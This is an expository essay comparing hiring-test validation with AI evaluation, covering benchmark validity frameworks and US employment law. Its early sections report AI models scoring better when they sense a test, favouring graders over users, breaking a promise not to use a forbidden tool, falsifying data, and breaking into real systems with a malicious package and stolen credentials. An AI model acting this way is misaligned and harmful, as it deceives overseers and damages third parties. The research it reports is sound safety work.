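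OpenAI made a simpler check on Astra. In the replayed coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, about 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The improvement evidently didn't come from stated awareness of being tested, though unstated awareness might have contributed. The replays were also somewhat recognisable. When a model was shown an original and a replay and had to pick the original, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

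### Behaving well for the grader

How an applicant fakes depends on what she thinks the employer wants. If she heard that the company admired ruthlessness, she would change her answers. An employer could measure this tendency by giving two copies of the same applicant opposite information about what it wants, which is impossible with people but feasible with models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did it in four steps:

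1. Choose two ways of doing something that are equally acceptable, such as two styles of writing a loop in a program.
2. Write a large set of fictional articles and textbooks in which the grader, the system that scores the model's work, rewards the first style, while someone else, such as the user or the developer's leadership, prefers the second.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
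4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

The difference is the grader gap:

gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other party would have a negative gap. If the grader's preference were not set against someone else's, the model might adopt the style only because it inferred that the user wanted it too.

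Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between parties other than the grader stayed small. They then tested honesty instead of programming style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then could not finish the task without it. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more late in training than early on. A good score on this test would have been weak evidence that the late version would be honest where no one was grading.

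They also validated the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training a model to exploit loopholes in its reward raised its average gap from 33 points to 86. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. This is better evidence of construct validity than most tests of language models have.

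For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to exploit loopholes. Anthropic later put this version in a simplified simulation of an earlier incident in which OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The model attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Faults in a trained objective can therefore affect behaviour well outside the tasks where the model learned to exploit them. Anthropic set out to produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

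### Real systems that a model called simulated

Developers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A model may also decide that nothing around it is real and behave worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

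In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote repeatedly that the internet it had reached was simulated.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but while it was working on the task during the incident, its reasoning clearly treated only 1% of the outputs as evidence of a real system.

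Anthropic has withdrawn its July explanation, which was essentially that Mythos 5 did harm because it thought nothing was real. That explanation relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers replayed Mythos 5's actions from just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

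Mythos 5's answers also depended on its audience, as an applicant's might. When asked whether its actions could cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real hardly changed this (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit instruction from the operator stopped it completely. Testing only whether Opus 4.7 could tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed the problem.

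Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. The company has since built a simulated version of the exercise and run each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. This time it was fake, so the test cannot establish what the newer models would do to real systems.

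The cause remains uncertain. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. It also regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate barrier, and another without those tasks. Anthropic released the second because staff found it much more usable and its slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between training runs. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-4o in 2025, when it gave users' approval more weight than testers' unease.

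### Developers who train for the test

A model can score too well on a test that it never recognises, because its developer trained it for that test. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each of them knows about some of the tasks that people need a model to do, and perhaps neither knows about all of them. The value of a model θ to society is its performance f(θ) on every task, weighted by the task's importance μ(f):

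U(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

But the developer wants a high published score. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training only for those tasks, even if it never sees the questions. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list that leaves out some tasks, there are circumstances in which this strategy produces a worse model for society than the developer could have built.

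They suggest keeping the tasks private and drawing one at random. The developer then has to prepare for anything that might come up. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it may even prepare for tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is then at most

4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task, and D measures how far the developer's expectations differ from the tasks' real importance. Suppose that coding, medical and legal questions deserve weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer expects 60%, 25% and 15%. D is then 0.10, and the loss is at most 0.4B. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, the guarantee is useful only if D is below a quarter.

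A score based on one random task is also very noisy. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by about k, but shows the developer more of what the evaluator cares about. In the simplest version of the repeated game, the limit on the loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of possible tasks. This limit guarantees nothing once the developer has seen N/3 tasks. With 1,200 possible tasks and 50 in each monthly test, that takes eight months. The evaluator therefore has to keep adding new kinds of task, because new questions of the existing kinds don't help.

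A safety test has to be private to guard against developers training for its exact tasks, and realistic to guard against models recognising it as a test by its style. Either property alone leaves the other kind of gaming possible.

### Which remedies carry over

The closest equivalent of a lie scale is counting how often a model mentions a test and discounting those results, as OpenAI did with Astra. This shares the lie scale's weakness, because it misses whatever the model doesn't state. Warnings are poorly suited to testing models. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems its task covered, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Such a warning is worth giving in real use, but a test that includes one mainly measures how the model behaves just after a warning.

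Forced choice seems the most promising of the hiring remedies. Højmark and colleagues' method resembles it, because neither programming style is better in itself and the model cannot please both parties. The method can work even if the model knows it is being tested.

A developer can also run the same test on a model thousands of times, which no employer could do with an applicant. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Replays can also show that a reassuring result was unusual. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

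Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into sentences. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated at 234 points in its reasoning, but at 44 of these the tool's translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. An early version of the model behaved well and repeatedly directed the user towards friends and a therapist, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise, which makes its good conduct weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test. However, the translations sometimes include invented content, and Anthropic treats such findings as weak evidence unless other methods agree. If a developer trained a model to produce reassuring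 translations, the translations would also become a target and, by Goodhart's law, a worse measure.

The most direct remedy is to observe ordinary work, as the cashiers' scanners recorded it. A developer can check samples of real use for misconduct without giving the model any sign that it is being tested, if users have agreed to this or the developer can protect their privacy. This measures typical behaviour, but only in situations that arise. A model may handle millions of coding tasks before it meets a misconfigured network and a task it cannot complete, so developers still have to stage such situations, and the model may recognise them as tests.

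## A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, and the frameworks proposed in response

Hiring tests usually come with a manual that reports validity studies, while language-model benchmarks usually come with a conference paper, which may not give reasons to believe that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and counted how many of the papers give such reasons. Two other groups proposed frameworks in 2025 for deciding what a benchmark score means.

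### How the reviewers chose and coded the papers

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark or test what language models can do, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read the papers in their own fields, rejected 77 and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

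Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which for a yes-or-no question means they gave the same answer 76% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely in both directions, each reviewer was right about 86% of the time. That error rate would barely affect a result near 50%, but it could turn a true figure of 3% into a reported 16%. The smaller percentages are therefore less certain, although some questions, such as whether a paper reports a statistical test, are probably easier to answer than average.

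### What the papers reported

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Picked at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Took all items from whatever data was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
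| Compared the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, and some benchmarks gave no definition, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often measured qualities with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on convenient data, and another 27.0% used it for some of their items. Convenient data can make a score misleading even if every question is sound. For example, some benchmarks borrow problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not show how well it would handle larger numbers.

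The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers counted arguments as well as data. A paper could qualify with only a suggestion that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did. An employer who defended a hiring test this way would have offered no evidence that the test predicts anything.

The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies develop without formal peer review, including some they may use to decide whether to release a model. A later audit, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), scored alignment benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of eight dimensions, such as whether a model gets credit for asking what an ambiguous request means. It concluded that the benchmarks measure too little of how a system behaves with its users after deployment.

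### The checklist, applied to a bias benchmark

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. They demonstrated the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found the benchmark generally valid for measuring school mathematics but less clearly valid for measuring "logical reasoning". The table applies the same headings to StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers a stereotyped continuation of a passage.

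| Heading | What it asks for | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | A precise definition, a stated scope and separate scores for each part | The definition is broad, but users can score gender, profession, race and religion separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Controls for unrelated skills and answer formats | A model may prefer a continuation because its wording is more common |
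| Build a representative dataset | Planned sampling, checked items and reworded versions | Crowdworkers relied on their own ideas of a stereotype |
| Acknowledge reused data | An account of what earlier datasets contributed | Mostly new material, so there is little to disclose |
| Prepare for contamination | Checks for test items in training data, and some private items | Some items are private, but recent models may have trained on the public ones |
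| Use statistics | Sample sizes and margins of error | An overall score of 51% means little without a margin |
| Analyse errors | A study of how and why models fail | Outside researchers published a list of pitfalls in such benchmarks in 2021 |
| Justify construct validity | Reasons for the design, and comparison with similar tests | Its gender results agree only weakly with those of WinoGender |

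A developer could reasonably use StereoSet to find passages to examine more closely, but the results do not support the claim that a high-scoring model is unbiased.

The checklist is weakest under its last heading, where researchers justify construct validity. Many of the other items require them to collect evidence, for example by testing for contamination or reporting uncertainty. Here they only have to give reasons for the design, compare the benchmark with similar ones and discuss its limitations. They can make that comparison in prose, without checking whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. A benchmark could therefore satisfy every heading and still measure the wrong thing.

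### From a concept to a score in four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that many of these faults arise because AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea, such as "stereotyping", to a dataset and a scoring rule without writing down exactly what they mean to measure. StereoSet's crowdworkers, for instance, had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

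The framework, which adapts one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, has four levels. The claim "this model is honest" shows how it works for an assistant that writes software:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by honesty: not lying, not misleading, admitting mistakes, keeping promises and not overstating confidence.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things people can observe. Here, the assistant is honest if its final report to the user gives a true account of its work. The definition has two indicators, the number of false statements in the report and the number of failures it leaves out. A report passes if both are zero.
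3. The measurement instrument is the procedure for counting. Annotators or an AI judge compare each report with a log of what the assistant did, following written instructions with examples.
4. The measurement is the result. Suppose that the developer applies the instrument to 500 tasks and 470 reports pass, a score of 94%.

Wallach and colleagues separate the second level from the third so that people who know nothing about machine learning can help debate the definitions. For example, a user may think an assistant that hides a failed test is dishonest, while the developer wants to count only false statements. A more accurate judge cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what dishonesty means.

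The definition can also change the score a lot. Suppose something went wrong in 50 of the 500 tasks, and all 30 bad reports came from those 50. The assistant was then honest in only 40% of the tasks where something went wrong, compared with 94% of all tasks. Both figures are correct, but a user deciding whether to trust a report of success after a difficult job needs the 40% figure.

Before anyone uses a score, the framework requires a process called interrogation, which draws on seven kinds of evidence:

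- face validity: whether the definition and procedure look reasonable to an outsider;
- content validity: whether the two indicators cover what matters about honest reporting, and whether the instructions match them;
- convergent validity: whether a second instrument, such as an expert audit, gives similar results;
- discriminant validity: whether the score differs from a measure of coding skill, since a weak model may misreport its work because it misread the log;
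- hypothesis validity: whether the score behaves as known facts require, for example by falling for a model that its developer trained to conceal failures;
- predictive validity: whether low scores predict outside events, such as users undoing the assistant's work;
- consequential validity: what happens because someone measures honesty this way.

Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say in general how much of this evidence is enough. They ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, and for a fresh check whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

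### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start instead with a claim that somebody wants to make from an existing benchmark. A user of their framework first decides whether the claim is about a construct or about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion. (Hiring psychologists use the word more narrowly.) The user then checks whether the benchmark measured that same thing or something else, and whether inferring the claim from the measurement depends on an unobserved quality.

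The answers determine which of five kinds of evidence matter most. A claim always needs content evidence, that the test covers the relevant cases, and external evidence, that the result holds in the settings the claim covers. The other three are criterion, construct and consequential evidence. Three claims based on the same score of 94% require very different amounts of work:

| Claim | Subject of the claim | Main evidence needed |
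|---|---|---|
| "Its reports on coding tasks like these are accurate 94% of the time" | The thing measured | Content and external |
| "Its reports on legal research will be accurate too" | A different measurable outcome | Also criterion: whether accuracy in coding reports predicts accuracy in legal ones |
| "This model is honest" | A construct | All five, including convergent and discriminant results |

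The developer can support the first claim by showing that the 500 tasks are typical. To support the third, the developer needs a theory of how honest reporting relates to other behaviour, such as keeping promises and admitting uncertainty, and tests of those relations. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues regard the lack of explicit networks for AI as a central obstacle.

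Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which supports claims about a model's ability to answer questions of that kind. Claims about general reasoning are much harder to support, because nobody had shown that GPQA separates reasoning from specialist knowledge or memorised facts.

The main practical advantage of Salaudeen and colleagues' framework is that it can support a narrow claim even when the benchmark is imperfect. A mathematics benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still predict scores on a linear algebra exam. The framework also requires stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, so the same evidence can justify using a model for puzzles but not for medical triage. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), by contrast, concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because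 they have too little validity evidence.

They grade the evidence for a claim as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same three grades for studies of whether AI systems might escape human control. To earn "reasonable" for construct validity, a study must distinguish its target from similar qualities, for example strategic deception from sycophancy. But grades depend on the reviewer's judgement, and neither framework's paper tests whether following the framework helps researchers produce more predictive scores.

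### Argument, cause and consequence

Psychologists disagree about what validity is, and AI researchers inherit the disagreement when they borrow the word.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. The tester writes down each step from a person's answers to the decision based on them, then looks for the steps most likely to fail. For the honesty score, the steps would be:

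1. scoring: the judge labels each report correctly;
2. generalisation: the 500 tasks represent the assistant's other coding work;
3. extrapolation: an assistant that reports honestly on code is honest elsewhere;
4. decision: a model with this score is safe to release.

Writing out the steps shows where more evidence would help. A better judge strengthens the first step, but a developer who has tested only coding has no evidence for the third. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework is close to Kane's view, since both validate claims instead of tests.

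Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this approach. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on anyone's arguments or evidence. A thermometer would measure temperature even if nobody had yet shown that it did. A correlation between honesty scores and good behaviour is not enough, because a third factor could raise both. Kane has resisted the demand for a causal theory because causes are hard to establish.

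The causes of a test score are easier to investigate in AI than in people, because a developer can copy a model, train the copy to conceal failures and see whether its score falls. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they tested their measure of reward-seeking on models they had trained to please particular parties.

Borsboom's definition sets no minimum for how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. Prejudice probably causes some of the differences in BBQ scores even if reasoning ability causes more of them, so BBQ could count as a valid test of bias and still be a poor one. The definition also excludes useful summaries of unrelated things. "Safety" may be only a label for several separate behaviours. If so, it causes none of them, and no test of it could be valid under this definition.

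Researchers also disagree about whether validity should include the consequences of testing. Messick included them, but blamed a test for a bad consequence only if the test left out part of the construct or measured something irrelevant. Wallach and colleagues go much further and include low pay for annotators, distress from reading offensive text, and feelings of exclusion among groups that nobody consulted. Theorists who want a narrower definition of validity object that such harms, however serious, do not make a score less accurate.

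An assistant trained on the honesty score may learn to write vague reports with no checkable statements, which would pass but tell the user little. That consequence belongs to validity even on Messick's narrower view, because the score would no longer reflect honest reporting. If annotators burn out from checking thousands of reports, the developer should fix their working conditions, but the score may be as accurate as before. Developers should record both kinds of consequence, but should not take good working conditions as evidence that a score is accurate.

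Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings extra legal duties for the developer. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses the real risk, the classification would be meaningless and create a false sense of security.

### Measuring alignment without a perfect definition

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, raises the more basic objection that nobody can measure alignment unless they can already state what they want. This is part of his broader argument that alignment is a problem of governance. An AI system acts for people he calls its principals, as an employee acts for an employer. It can fail them because its objective is wrong, because they cannot see what it is doing, or because different principals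 want different things.

His objection to benchmarks concerns the first kind of failure and runs as follows:

1. To measure how far a system's objective departs from the true one, a researcher has to state the true objective formally.
2. For complex social or ethical goals, nobody can do so, which is why developers train on a proxy.
3. If anyone had a reliable measure of the difference, developers could use it to build a better proxy.
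4. Measuring alignment therefore requires the very thing whose absence caused the problem.

LaCroix accepts that measurement may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks. For sufficiently complex objectives, he concludes that it is impossible in principle.

The first step asks for too much. Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validation for qualities that have no adequate criterion, and psychologists have studied anxiety for decades without a formula for it. A researcher can also detect some errors in a reward without knowing the true reward of any answer. Let r* again be what the developers want and r̃ the signal they train on, so that the gap for an answer is r* − r̃. If two answers A and B deserve the same true reward, then

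gap for B − gap for A = r̃(A) − r̃(B)

The unknown r* cancels out. Suppose A is B with an added compliment, everyone agrees the compliment doesn't make the answer better, and the reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.6. The gaps differ by 0.5, so the reward model is wrong about at least one of the two answers. Sharma and colleagues used this logic when they changed only the information a model was given about the user's opinion of a piece of writing.

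LaCroix's third step is more plausible, but a reliable measure does not always lead to a reliable training signal. An expert may need an hour to check a report, which is feasible for 500 reports but not for the millions of answers in a training run. A measure can also stop working well once developers train on it. They can still use it to improve the proxy gradually, and they avoid circularity by checking the new proxy with a different measure.

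Part of the objection still holds, because each comparison reveals one kind of error that someone has already thought of, and no collection of comparisons amounts to a complete measure of alignment. Deciding that two answers deserve the same reward is also a value judgement that people may disagree about. A developer can measure honesty under each of two rival definitions, but somebody still has to decide which score counts.

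LaCroix wants release decisions to rest on inductive risk, the balance of harms if the decision is wrong, rather than on measurement. But that calculation also needs evidence about the model. Suppose that releasing a dishonest model would do 20 times as much harm as holding back an honest one. Release is then the better choice only if the probability that the model is dishonest is below 1/21, or about 5%. Even rough measurements would be a better basis for estimating that probability than no measurements.

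### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

When an outside outcome exists, researchers can check a benchmark against it. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, cite a study in which scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance. They tried to repair existing benchmarks by changing how much each question counts.

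They started with the answers that more than 4,000 models had given to about 21,000 questions on a public leaderboard. Each model's new score is a weighted sum of its results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x is the model's result on a question and w is the weight of that question. If people prefer model i to model j, the method adjusts the weights to reduce

log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, applied to whole models instead of single answers. Personnel psychologists do much the same when they score biodata empirically.

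The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table shows rank correlations with the target ranking for models with at least 70 billion parameters. The reward models ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA supplied the rankings.

| Target ranking | Unweighted benchmarks | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
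| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The first column matters more to anyone who uses a leaderboard to choose an assistant. Combined scores on these benchmarks barely predicted which large models would rank as more helpful or honest. Reweighting greatly improved the correlation in three of the four cases, but in the fourth it did no better than the best single task.

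However, reward models, not people, produced these rankings by scoring answers to a separate instruction-following benchmark. The honesty rankings came from reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. A correlation of 0.71 with such a ranking shows that the benchmark can predict how a reward model ranks other models. If that reward model gives long answers higher scores, the new weights will emphasise questions on which models with long answers do well. The rankings used as the criterion therefore still need validating, as the Army's training grades did.

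Developers also often release one design in several sizes, so the training data may have included smaller versions of a large model in the test. The weights might work less well for a new design.

Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that anyone who already has a trustworthy ranking may not need the benchmark. Hiring suggests an answer, since an employer already knows how well its current staff perform and uses a test to predict how well applicants will perform. A developer could likewise learn the weights from models that people have used for months, then apply them to a new model before its release.

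Collecting enough data would be difficult, because the method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers could identify the right 20 only after seeing the results. The study was possible because the leaderboard publishes each model's result on every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that results from all evaluations should be published this way, and notes that research explicitly assessing benchmark validity remains limited.

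### How much work makes the hiring comparison

Very little published work compares how AI training signals and hiring tests are validated. No study appears to take a trained objective through the whole process an employer would follow, from job analysis to a validity study to a check for unequal results between groups.

Some ideas from personnel selection have appeared individually in work on AI evaluation. Salaudeen and colleagues list contamination, deficiency and restricted range among the risks to an AI evaluation, and cite Brogden and Taylor's 1950 paper for the first two. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) proposed choosing constructs first and then checking each test's reliability and validity, but drew on psychological testing in general. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) comes closer to job analysis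 because it assesses which tasks suit a system's abilities.

Researchers have also given hiring tests to language models. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), models answered a standard questionnaire for software engineers and received a hiring recommendation. Even if such a questionnaire predicts how well people do the job, someone would have to repeat the validity study on models before their scores meant anything. Wallach and colleagues warn against using tests designed for people on AI without such a study.

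Most research on personnel selection and AI is about systems that choose people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews these systems and applies the usual requirements of job analysis and content, criterion and construct evidence to them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested whether language models choose the better qualified of two applicants. Most models did so more than 95% of the time when the résumés differed most, but many fell below 90% when the résumés were most alike. A reward model performs a similar task when it chooses between two answers, so its developers could adopt methods from research on hiring systems.

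## The US Uniform Guidelines: when unequal results oblige an employer to validate a test

An employer in the United States can use a hiring test for years without checking whether it predicts anything. The duty to check usually begins when the test screens out one race, sex or ethnic group at a much higher rate than another. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job. In 1978 four federal agencies explained how to do this in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In 2026 the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, and the main agency that enforced them planned to withdraw its version.

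### Two employers without good evidence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before it took effect in July 1965, Duke Power had employed Black workers at one of its North Carolina power stations only in the lowest-paid department. The station's better-paid departments required a high school diploma, and the company added two written tests on the day the law took effect. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

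The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled that this did not matter, because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of hiring practices as well as the motives behind them. An employer could keep a requirement that excluded far more Black than white workers only if the requirement was related to job performance. Duke Power had never checked whether its diploma and test requirements were. The limited evidence suggested they were not, since employees who had joined the better departments earlier, without a diploma or a test, were still doing their jobs well.

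The Albemarle Paper Company at least tried to produce evidence. Shortly before its own trial, it hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at its mill and designed a concurrent study. Supervisors compared workers two at a time and chose the one who did the better job, and the company compared these choices with the workers' test scores. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) the Supreme Court rejected the study for several reasons:

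- The supervisors had no clear standard, so nobody could tell what they had judged or whether they had all judged the same thing.
- The tests predicted the supervisors' choices in some groups of jobs but not in others.
- The study concentrated on jobs near the top of the promotion ladder, although the company gave the tests to people starting at the bottom.
- The workers in the study were experienced and white, while many applicants were neither.

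Albemarle's supervisors did almost exactly what raters do in RLHF. A developer who gives raters no definition of "helpful" has the first of these faults. The last two also have AI equivalents, such as validating a reward model on easy questions from one group of users and then applying it to everyone.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Title VII had created, issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* together with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it.

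### The three steps of a case

The Supreme Court made these cases harder for workers to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), which concerned a salmon cannery in Alaska. Most of the cannery workers were not white, while most workers in the company's better jobs were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, and that workers had to identify the particular practice that caused it. The employer then only had to offer some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

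Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that attacks the Guidelines, sets out the steps of a case under the Act:

1. Disparity: the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
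2. Job-relatedness: the employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Less harmful alternative: the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would reduce the disparity.

At the second step, the employer must persuade the court, which is a heavier burden than offering a plausible reason. The Act does not specify how strong the link to the job must be.

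The third step depends on what psychologists know about the alternatives. Structured interviews usually produce smaller gaps between racial groups than tests of mental ability, and the 2022 re-estimate ranked them as better predictors. A worker who challenges an ability test therefore has a stronger argument now than in 1998. But interviews take more staff time, and the employer can argue that a more expensive alternative is not equally effective.

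Anthropic's choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5 shows how much the words "equally effective" matter. Staff had found the released version much more usable, so a critic who had to prove that the other version, which appeared safer, was equally effective would probably have lost.

### The four-fifths rule

The agencies use a simple rule to decide which disparities deserve attention. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

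Suppose an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which is below 0.8. To reach 0.8 with the same 60 hires, the employer would have to give at least six more of the jobs to Black applicants, which would make the rates 52.5% and 45%.

The ratio takes no account of chance, which statisticians measure by dividing the gap between two rates by its standard error:

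z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for everyone together. By a common convention, a z above about 2 is statistically significant. The two methods can disagree:

| Hired from each group | Rates | Ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80, 12 of 40 | 60%, 30% | 0.5 | 3.1 | Fails | Significant |
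| 10 of 20, 7 of 20 | 50%, 35% | 0.7 | 1.0 | Fails | Not significant |
| 5,000 of 10,000, 4,500 of 10,000 | 50%, 45% | 0.9 | 7.1 | Passes | Highly significant |

In the second row, an employer who picked 17 of the 40 applicants at random would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. If one job had gone to someone from the other group, the ratio would have been 8/9, or 0.89, and the employer would have passed. In the third row, random selection would produce such a gap less than once in 100 billion attempts, and the gap means 500 fewer jobs for the second group.

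Under the Guidelines, the agencies may disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers, and may act on a smaller gap that is both statistically and practically significant. The four-fifths rule is therefore a rule of thumb, and courts often rely on significance tests as well.

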